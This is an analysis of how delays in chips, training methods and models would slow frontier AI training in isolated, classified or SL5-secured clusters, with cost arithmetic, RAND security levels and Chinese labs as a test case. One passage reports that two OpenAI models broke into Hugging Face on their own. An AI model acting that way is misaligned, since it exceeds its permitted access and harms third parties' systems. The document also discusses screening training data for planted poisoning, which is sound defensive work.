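In the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry therefore go too far in saying that it left nobody responsible for making sure that AI systems are reliable. It is unconfirmed whether the three officials submitted the methods. But the memorandum provides no money for the work, so Kane and Chaudhry's complaint about capacity is still valid.

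The two sides are partly arguing about different tests. An authorization to operate mainly covers whether a system will keep its data safe, and may reveal very little about whether a model gives good advice on a target or invents a source. When a provider adds a new model to an approved platform, the security review can reasonably be short because the network and access controls haven't changed. But the model's behavior may be very different, and the earlier approval is no evidence about it.

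Carroll would cut paperwork but keep a security check before launch. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had suggested dropping compliance work before authorization. She rejects this because no fine can undo a leak of sensitive data. She wants officials to publish a short list of critical controls and check those first. AI systems would then attack the software continuously to find weaknesses. For most products, this approach seems better than having an assessor who may not understand the technology review several hundred controls.

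On October 23, 2026, the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, a program to speed up the approval of vendors' software, and it plans to have frontier AI models do the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Automated tests could cut weeks of work to hours. But federal law still requires a government official to accept the risk, so unless the Army also appoints more of these officials, finished test reports may still wait for their approval.

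## What a given delay would cost a frontier training program

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the delayed item improves. If a quantity improves by a factor g each year, a site that always receives it L years late is behind by

handicap = g^L

If each year's new chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy as the previous year's, a site one year behind needs 1.4 times the energy for the same work, and a site two years behind needs 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times. A site one month behind needs 1.4^(1/12) ≈ 1.03 times the energy, or about 3% more.

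A training program may bring in chips, training methods and finished models from outside. These three improve at very different rates, and chips and models reached the classified regions with very different lags, so the effect of a delay needs to be calculated separately for each.

### Late chips

The 1.4 comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Performance per dollar has grown slightly faster than performance per watt, at 49% a year since 2023, according to a November 2026 update from Epoch AI. A site one year behind would therefore pay about 1.5 times as much for the same computing power, or less if the older chips have become cheaper.

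How often a site replaces its chips makes no difference to the comparison, provided both sites do it equally often. Suppose two sites buy chips every four years on the same dates, and the isolated one always gets designs that are a year old. Just before the next purchase, the open site's chips are four years behind the newest and the isolated site's are five years behind:

1.4^5 ÷ 1.4^4 = 1.4

Just after the purchase, the open site's chips are new and the isolated site's are one year behind, so the four years cancel and the ratio is again 1.4.

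The handicap grows if the isolated site keeps its chips longer than a commercial site does, which it might do to avoid bringing in new equipment. A site that replaces everything every four years has had its chips for two years on average, while a site on a six-year cycle has had them for three. That extra year doubles the one-year lag to two years, and at a factor of 1.4 per year the average handicap becomes 1.4^2 = 1.96.

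Nvidia's H100 and B200 show what one real step between generations is worth. By the commonly quoted specifications, the H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second at 700 watts, and the B200 about 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for the chips alone:

| Chip | Number of chips | Operations per second, all chips |
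|---|---|---|
| H100 | 143,000 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| B200 | 100,000 | 2.25 × 10^20 |

The B200 site gets 1.6 times as much computing power from the same electricity. To match it, the H100 site would need about 227,000 chips and 159 megawatts. If the H100 site couldn't get more electricity, a training run that took 90 days on B200s would take about 143 days there.

No real training run reaches these peak speeds, but the ratio holds if both chips fall short by about the same proportion. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't, so a developer who managed to train at that precision would gain more than a factor of 1.6.

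AWS released the two chips 22 months apart. If efficiency had grown 1.4-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's longer trend, the B200 would have been about 1.85 times as efficient as the H100. Based on the specifications, it is only 1.6 times as efficient, a gain of 29% a year. For recent Nvidia chips, a delay may therefore increase energy use somewhat less than the longer trend suggests.

### Generations and training runs

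Chips improve in generations, but the formula spreads that improvement evenly over time. At any moment, a site 13 months behind has either the current generation or the previous one, so its handicap is either 1 or 1.6. The formula gives 1.32 (29% a year for 13 months), which is correct only as an average over the cycle.

Timing matters even more for training runs because they last weeks or months, and developers usually finish them on the chips they started with. A new chip that arrives in the second week is usually of no use until the next run.

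Suppose two sites both start a training run every six months, and the isolated one gets each new chip two months late. If a chip goes on sale three months before a run, both sites can use it and the delay has no effect. If it goes on sale one month before, it reaches the isolated site too late and has to wait for the next run, six months later. With random release dates, this would happen one time in three, so the isolated site would start using new chips two months later on average, the same as the original delay. But a planner who knows roughly when the next chip is due could postpone a run by a few weeks and avoid most of that loss.

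A site can also make up for older chips by buying more of them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At OpenAI's rate, spending rises by 40% in less than four months, so a developer could offset the 40% handicap of year-old chips by spending now what it would otherwise spend four months later.

This would be expensive, though. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 40% more would have cost about $4 billion more. Electricity is harder to get than money, especially at a single secure site. The record for power capacity in one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, even the largest sites take about five months to add 40%.

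### Late training methods

Methods improve much faster than chips. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. If methods improve threefold a year, a site one month behind needs

3^(1/12) = 1.10

times the computation, or about 10% more, and a site one year behind needs three times as much. Less than four months' delay in methods then costs as much as a full year's delay in chips.

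A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits this figure to a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about threefold, but with a different method. It measures how fast open models of a given ability became cheaper to run, then removes the part that came from cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

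These estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. In the same informal post, Epoch AI's author gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers find ways to match an existing capability level with less compute.

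| Yearly improvement in methods | Extra computation if one month late | Computation needed if one year late |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6% | 2 times |
| 3-fold | 10% | 3 times |
| 10-fold | 21% | 10 times |
| 60-fold | 41% | 60 times |

A training program could afford a one-month delay in every row of the table. A one-year delay might only be expensive, or it might keep the program from reaching the frontier, and the evidence doesn't show which.

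Progress in methods includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and the data may account for much of the measured progress. This data includes text written by other models and practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. An isolated site could have the newest training code and still fall behind because its data is old.

Progress also comes unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with the size of the run, from about sixfold in one small experiment to 26-fold in another that used 30 times as much computation. Applying this result to large models requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, so the exact totals are unreliable.

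Still, if a few big changes account for most progress, how much a site loses by missing a year depends on the year. Every serious developer already has the transformer, and a late site might lose much less than a factor of three in a year without a breakthrough, but could lose more in a year with one. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

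The formula covers only what a developer gets from outside. A frontier developer invents many of its own methods, and the lag for those methods is just the time it takes to get its code into the cluster.

### From a handicap to months behind

The effects of late chips and late methods multiply. If both arrive a year late, the site needs 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times the power of an up-to-date site to train an equally good model. If the chips are 13 months late, as AWS's first H100s in the Secret cloud were, but the methods are only one month late, it needs 1.44 × 1.10 = 1.58 times the power.

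To see how old the resulting model would be, compare the handicap with the speed of the whole field. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve threefold, the frontier's effective computation (actual computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. A site with the same power supply as its rivals is then behind by

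months behind = 12 × log(handicap) ÷ log(15)

| Situation | Handicap | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips one year late | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Methods one year late | 3 | 5 |
| Both one year late | 4.2 | 6 |
| A tenth of the computation, methods up to date | 10 | 10 |

A site that gets everything a year late therefore produces models only about six months behind its rivals'. This is because it also builds larger clusters each year, and that growth accounts for more than half of the field's progress in the calculation.

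The result is sensitive to both growth rates. If methods improve tenfold a year, the six months become eight. If developers stop increasing training computation, a site that receives methods a year late is a full year behind. Epoch AI's author thinks something like this halt may have begun, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

### Experiments before the main run

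Developers do most of their computing before the final training run begins. They test ideas on small models, discard most of the ideas, and try the rest on larger models. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up a small share of research computing spending at all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. That share may have changed, since OpenAI planned to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

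These are shares of money. Final runs keep the chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculations is somewhat higher.

The cost of old chips therefore depends on how much of the work happens in isolation. Suppose the final run takes 20% of a developer's research computing, and the isolated site's chips are a year old. If only the final run is isolated, the total cost is

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.08

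times what it would have been, an increase of 8%. If the experiments are isolated too, the increase is 40%. A developer with a fixed supply of power would instead have to run about 30% fewer experiments, and would probably discover new methods more slowly. The cheaper arrangement has an obvious drawback, because an intruder in the connected cluster could steal the methods even if the final model was safe.

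### Late finished models

A training program also uses finished models, for example to write code, analyze experiments or produce training data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the progress of such models by the length of the tasks they can do. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, since the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

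Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for November, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The formula becomes

handicap = 2^(months late ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | How many times shorter the time horizon is |
|---|---|
| 35 days (GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's classified clouds) | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
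| 12 months | 10 |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a site one year behind would have models with time horizons of a little under three hours.

Older measurements give a smaller but still large handicap. METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and put it at about two hours and 17 minutes, roughly a twelfth of 27 hours. The formula would give a twentieth over the 15 and a half months in between. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but progress may also have been slower at the start of that period.

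An error in the time horizons that affects every model equally doesn't change the handicap, because it cancels out when one model is compared with another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the handicap for a one-year delay at a factor of between eight and 13.

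However, increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship was fairly regular above 30 minutes, where current models are, so this is mainly a reason not to apply the formula to early models.

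A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI and Google's published data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the handicap, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, late models handicap a research team less than the table suggests.

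A tenfold shorter time horizon doesn't necessarily cut output tenfold, because people can spend their own time dividing a long task into pieces that an older model can handle. Multiplying the handicap for finished models by the ones for chips and methods would count some of the same progress twice, because better chips and methods are part of why models improve.

Late models could also slow the research itself, and this effect may be growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

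Doubling the speed of progress has the same effect as doubling the delay, so it squares the factor by which a delayed program falls behind. If methods used to improve threefold a year and now improve twice as fast, a one-year delay puts a program behind by a factor of nine, and a one-month delay puts it behind by a factor of 1.2.

That assessment is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The three measures that showed a speedup in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* were concentrated in those fields. But programming is a large part of what an AI developer needs done.

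### Chinese labs as a test case

US export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips for years, so those developers are the closest real example of frontier training on restricted hardware. Their best models are only a few months behind the leading models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models on public sale. For each downloadable model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

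Other measures put the gap at anything from four months to 12:

- Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.
- Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on important tests.

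The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

All of these gaps are short considering how little computing power the Chinese companies have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the earlier calculation, a developer with a tenth of the computation and equally good methods would be about ten months behind. That matches the gap on the private tests but is much longer than the gap on the public ones.

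Epoch AI doubts that these companies invent new methods faster than their richer rivals, and thinks copying published ideas helps both sides. The most convincing explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computation severalfold but doesn't close it. If it narrowed the gap to threefold, the same calculation would give a lag of about five months, close to the four that Epoch AI measured.

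Chinese developers can also get around the hardware restrictions by smuggling in newer chips or renting them through the cloud. How much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training ran on such chips is unconfirmed, so its 93 days can't be used to measure how much old chips slow a developer down.

Access to chips doesn't fully explain the lag either. The best American open model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, almost twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells.

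A rich American developer could fill an isolated cluster with newer chips than most Chinese companies can buy, but the Chinese companies are connected to the internet. They can read a new paper or download a software update the day it appears, and send millions of questions to a rival's model. The isolated developer would have to bring all of that across the boundary, though the amount of data is manageable. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude. At about four bytes each, they would take up 400 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

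## Which causes of delay would apply to an isolated training cluster

Two of the main causes of government lag, low demand and the wait for official approval, would largely disappear at a cluster that an AI developer built and ran for its own training. The developer would still have to bring software across a guarded boundary, repair machines without remote help from the manufacturer, and inspect new hardware. With good preparation, those steps should take days or weeks. Isolation could hinder the developer more than these delays do, by slowing down its researchers and confining each training run to one site.

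### Training in classified regions so far

The classified regions offer no direct evidence on frontier training, because there appears to be no public record of anyone training a frontier model from scratch in one. The known uses all start with an already trained model, though an agency might keep a training project secret.

Some agencies only run models. Claude was available on the Pentagon's classified networks because of a 2024 deal in which Palantir and AWS supplied the secure software and cloud services, according to Fortune (2026).

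Other projects would adapt an existing model. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was preparing secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train models on classified data. A copy of an existing model would train on the classified data in an accredited data center, after a trial with unclassified data. In June, Palantir introduced a product that lets agencies train Nvidia's open Nemotron models on their own data in air-gapped systems, according to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026). Adapting a model usually takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so these projects won't show how isolation would affect a frontier training run lasting months.

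The closest precedent is at a company, OpenAI, which was training its frontier models without internet access by October 2026, according to *OpenAI now trains its frontier AI models with no internet access* (seldon.report, 2026). This may be much looser than an air gap, since the cluster could still be connected to OpenAI's offices and other data centers. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Security experts interviewed afterward for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that air-gapped testing might become essential for models with the strongest hacking abilities.

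### What the strictest designs require

The best-known argument for isolating training is the risk of theft by foreign governments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels. A Level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, while a Level 5 (SL5) system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND concluded that existing products and standard practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined state of that kind. One reason is that such states collect software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. An earlier RAND study found that after an attacker discovers such a flaw, a median of five years passes before someone else does.

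For SL5, RAND would therefore keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, and it expects training to take place on that network. No more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave the network each month. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need ten months to copy it out.

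The 50-gigabyte limit covers only outgoing data. Chips, code and training data travel inward, so inspection and approval determine how late they are.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops RAND's outline into a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It divides the isolated network into two zones. "Weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. In the larger zone around the enclaves, researchers can try out code that hasn't been fully reviewed. This zone has no outside connections either, but it can include several sites, even offices in San Francisco, linked by encrypted lines.

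Training needs direct access to the weights, so it happens in an enclave, but much of the experimental work can be done in the larger zone, where the rules are looser.

### The causes one by one

| Cause of government lag | At a privately run isolated cluster |
|---|---|
| Low demand | Disappears, because the developer is the only customer |
| Scarce chips | Remains, but delays open clusters too |
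| Secure buildings | Mostly a delay before opening, but can return with upgrades |
| Missing software | Smaller, because training needs few cloud services |
| Guarded boundary | Remains |
| Repairs without remote access | Remains |
| Hardware inspection | Remains |
| Authorization | Disappears unless the government runs the site or requires approval |

The M6id server took 37 months to reach AWS's Secret Region, probably because customers there could manage without it. A developer building a training cluster has already decided to use the chips, and can order tens of thousands of them and install them at the start.

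Very strict security could still delay the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can keep their memory private even from the server they are plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips did not meet this requirement in March 2026 because their protection relied on the server's main processor. Manufacturers need years to develop such features and have to include them before they finalize a chip's design. If suitable chips came out one generation late, the cluster would need about 1.6 times as much electricity for the same work, based on the change from the H100 to the B200. A developer might well prefer the newer chip with weaker protection.

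Inspection would take a lot of labor but needn't take long. The draft standard calls for testing only a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, along with physical checks of critical hardware, for example by X-ray. RAND also suggests inspecting every device on the isolated network about once a week, looking for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden electronics. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. At ten minutes per server, the weekly inspection would take

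12,500 × 10 = 125,000 minutes, or about 2,080 hours,

which is full-time work for 52 people. RAND wouldn't let anyone work on the system alone, so the developer would need 104. They could do most of this while the cluster was running.

Repairs are more likely to cause delays. Under the draft standard, the manufacturer's engineers would have to come to the building, and a fully vetted employee would have to escort them throughout. RAND wouldn't allow staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to investigate a serious breakdown. The developer could avoid some of these delays by storing spare parts on site and training its own repair staff.

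The lack of cloud services that holds back government users would matter much less for a training cluster, which mainly needs servers, storage, a fast network and the developer's own code. However, most machine-learning software relies on many smaller packages written by other people. RAND doubts that the popular platforms would pass a strict security review, and expects that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. The developer could do most of that work before the cluster opened, but would also have to review later versions.

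The building would also take time to construct. An SL5 facility needs radio shielding and double-door entrances, and it can have no windows except where safety codes require them. Any pipe or cable that passes through the wall must not weaken the shielding. If later chips need more cooling, the shielded wall could therefore need changes as well as the cooling system.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data center of the same size. The largest developers could afford the total, given what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

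### When authorization would return

RAND doesn't consider government accreditation necessary for SL5, even though it wants protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence. Under the draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. That would avoid waits like the eight and a half months between GPT-4's installation and approval. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know how much assurance self-certification provides.

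Authorization would again be a cause of delay if the government ran the site. Nevo proposes facilities that the government would own and operate in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Such a site would probably need an authorization to operate before training could begin.

The government could also require approval for private sites. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop from NIST, the US standards agency, included a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a security framework for AI data centers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). A workshop doesn't create an obligation, but a future requirement could build on this work.

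Staff might be delayed even longer than equipment. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called US clearance processes "too slow to be workable for the AI industry." She added that developers rely heavily on technical staff who aren't US citizens, some of whom may be irreplaceable. The draft standard therefore uses private background checks. If a future rule required government clearances instead, a developer could have a working cluster that some of its best engineers weren't allowed to enter.

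### What training needs from outside

A developer can bring in each import at intervals, keep a copy inside the cluster, or do the work that needs it elsewhere. The frequencies here are rough.

| Import | How often | Batches | Copy inside | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and parts | New designs every 6 to 14 months; parts constantly | Good for upgrades | Good for spare parts | Test new designs at an open site |
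| Drivers and security patches | Monthly; urgent fixes within days | Good for routine updates | Keep old versions as a fallback | Test updates on a matching machine |
| Training code | Daily | Too slow during development | Write it inside the larger isolated zone | Faster, but methods are easier to steal |
| Research results | Daily | Good | Easy, because papers are small | Staff can read at an open office |
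| Fresh data | Mostly before a run | Good | Store the full training set | Collect and filter it |
| Tools and websites for reinforcement learning | Continuously | Too slow | Best option | Exposes the weights |

The hardest choice concerns training code. Isolating only the final run is cheaper, but it leaves the developer's methods exposed, and these may fit in a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting methods from highly capable states could also require isolated facilities, along with limits on remote work, travel and communication. A developer that fears losing its methods as much as its weights would therefore need to isolate more than the final run.

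New training data is easier to move than to check. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes and would cross a one-gigabit-per-second link in about a week. But the draft standard requires all of it to be held in a separate area while software scans for material that an attacker may have planted to corrupt the model. People then review what the software flags.

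The amount of human work depends on how often the software flags a document. Suppose it flags one in 1,000, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing the 10,000 flagged documents in a monthly update of 10 million would take about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people. An initial training set of 10 billion documents would take about 830,000 hours, too many to complete before a run. The draft standard allows developers to check a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues say that current detection methods can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers, so the protection would be limited in either case.

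Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is the part of training that depends most on a fast connection. A model learning to use a search engine may send a query, read a page and choose its next step within seconds, so monthly data imports would be too slow. The developer could build a local search engine over stored copies of websites. The copies would go out of date, but a model could still learn to search by using old pages. Many mathematics and programming tasks need only a computer that runs code and checks the answer.

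Websites that respond to the user are harder to copy. To train a model to book flights, the developer would have to build a simulated booking site, and the model might learn habits that fail on real ones. But a model that misbehaves in a simulation can't harm anyone else's systems.

Late access to finished models, which could seriously harm a training program, would mostly stop being a problem because a frontier developer's own newest model would already be inside the isolated network. The developer would lose only the use of its competitors' models.

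### A six-month run with monthly imports

Suppose a developer trains a model for 180 days on 100,000 GPUs. The developer installs the chips and stores the training data before the run begins. Every 30 days it closes a batch of new software, papers and data, then screens and tests the batch for five days, so the batch that closes on day 30 is ready on day 35.

A paper published on a random day waits 15 days on average for the batch to close and five more for the checks, a total of 20 days. If methods improve threefold a year, a rate that RAND also gives, the average delay raises the computation needed by a factor of

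3^(20/365) = 1.06,

or 6%. A paper that just misses a batch waits 35 days, which raises the figure to 11%. Both figures probably overstate the harm to the current run, because developers avoid changing their methods halfway through.

The developer needs a faster route for urgent security patches than a monthly batch, which could take 35 days to deliver them. RAND calls for production systems at Security Level 3 and above to receive critical updates within seven days.

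Now suppose a fault in a network driver stops the run on day 70. On an open cluster, the manufacturer sees the error report that day and has a working fix in place two days later. On the isolated cluster, several people must approve the release of the error report, which takes a day. When the fix arrives, staff spend a day testing it. They then wait another 24 hours, the minimum RAND suggests before anyone can approve a change to code that handles the weights.

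| Event | Open cluster | Isolated, urgent route | Isolated, next monthly batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run stops | Day 70 | Day 70 | Day 70 |
| Manufacturer gets the error report | Day 70 | Day 71 | Day 71 |
| Manufacturer supplies a fix | Day 72 | Day 73 | Day 73 |
| Run resumes | Day 72 | Day 75 | Day 95 |
| Time lost | 2 days | 5 days | 25 days |

Isolation costs three extra days with the urgent route and 23 without it. If each GPU costs $2 an hour, the whole cluster costs

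100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day,

so the urgent route loses about $14 million more than the open cluster, and the monthly batch loses about $110 million more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from an incident. A manager who faces a $110 million loss has a strong reason to break the rules, so the developer should set up the urgent route before the run begins.

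A copy of the old software could save even more time. If the faulty driver came in with the batch that opened on day 65, staff could restore the previous version without the manufacturer's help and restart from the last saved state, perhaps within hours.

By the earlier delay formula, a 6% handicap puts a model about eight days behind. The urgent fix adds three days, so this run would finish about 11 days behind an open competitor. The durations other than the 24-hour wait are invented, and the example assumes that the researchers work as fast in isolation as they did before.

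### Whether isolation would slow research too much

Critics of isolation doubt that researchers could keep up their pace. A late import causes about the same delay each year, but the delay from slower research grows. Suppose an isolated developer's own progress in methods slows by 20%, and the developer gets no help from public research. After one year its methods have improved by a factor of 3^0.8 = 2.4 instead of 3, so it needs 1.25 times as much computation as it otherwise would. After two years it needs 1.55 times as much. By the earlier formula, it falls about another month behind each year.

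The 20% figure is only an illustration. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would seriously interfere with legitimate work.

Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in her talk that the extreme separation of information used in secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers. She also thought few leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

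The experts also disagreed about the benefits. Some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought Level 3 would be enough against anyone. Full isolation would be a poor investment if either group was right.

Restricting a run to one site could delay a developer more than late imports do. Under the draft standard, each weight enclave occupies a single facility, and staff must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. A developer that would otherwise combine two equal sites for a run loses half its computing power, which puts it about three months behind by the same formula. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites might be infeasible under this rule, but speculate that separate sites could do reinforcement learning and exchange results once a day by physical delivery. A developer with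 enough power at a single site would avoid the problem.

Supporters of isolation reply that good design can remove most of the delay. The draft standard already addresses several of Thiergart's objections by allowing private background checks and letting engineers work from city offices on the isolated network and test new ideas outside the enclaves. RAND found that carefully restricted software for working with the weights could ease the conflict between security and productivity.

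Developers can also prepare while they are still connected. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to developers' chief information security officers, recommends recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and laying network cables in advance. A developer could then use the website records to decide what to copy before disconnecting. The post argues that such projects would hardly affect productivity, which is plausible for the preparation but doesn't show how well people would work once disconnected.

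Nevo makes a similar argument for the government. He writes that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the danger justifies it. He also writes that developers are unlikely to go first, because a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of that disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign ones.

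The argument for preparing early is strong because the site would take years to build. In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible," and SecurityWeek reported that some measures, including completely isolated networks, could take five years. Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that decides to isolate its training without having prepared would have to either stop training for much longer or continue on a connected cluster.

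That decision may come before the facilities are ready. On the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Automation would make the weights more valuable to a thief, but it might also make isolation less of a hindrance. AI models can do research inside the isolated network, where limits on travel and remote work don't affect them. They would still need papers and data from outside, but delays to human staff from isolation would matter less as the models did more of the research.
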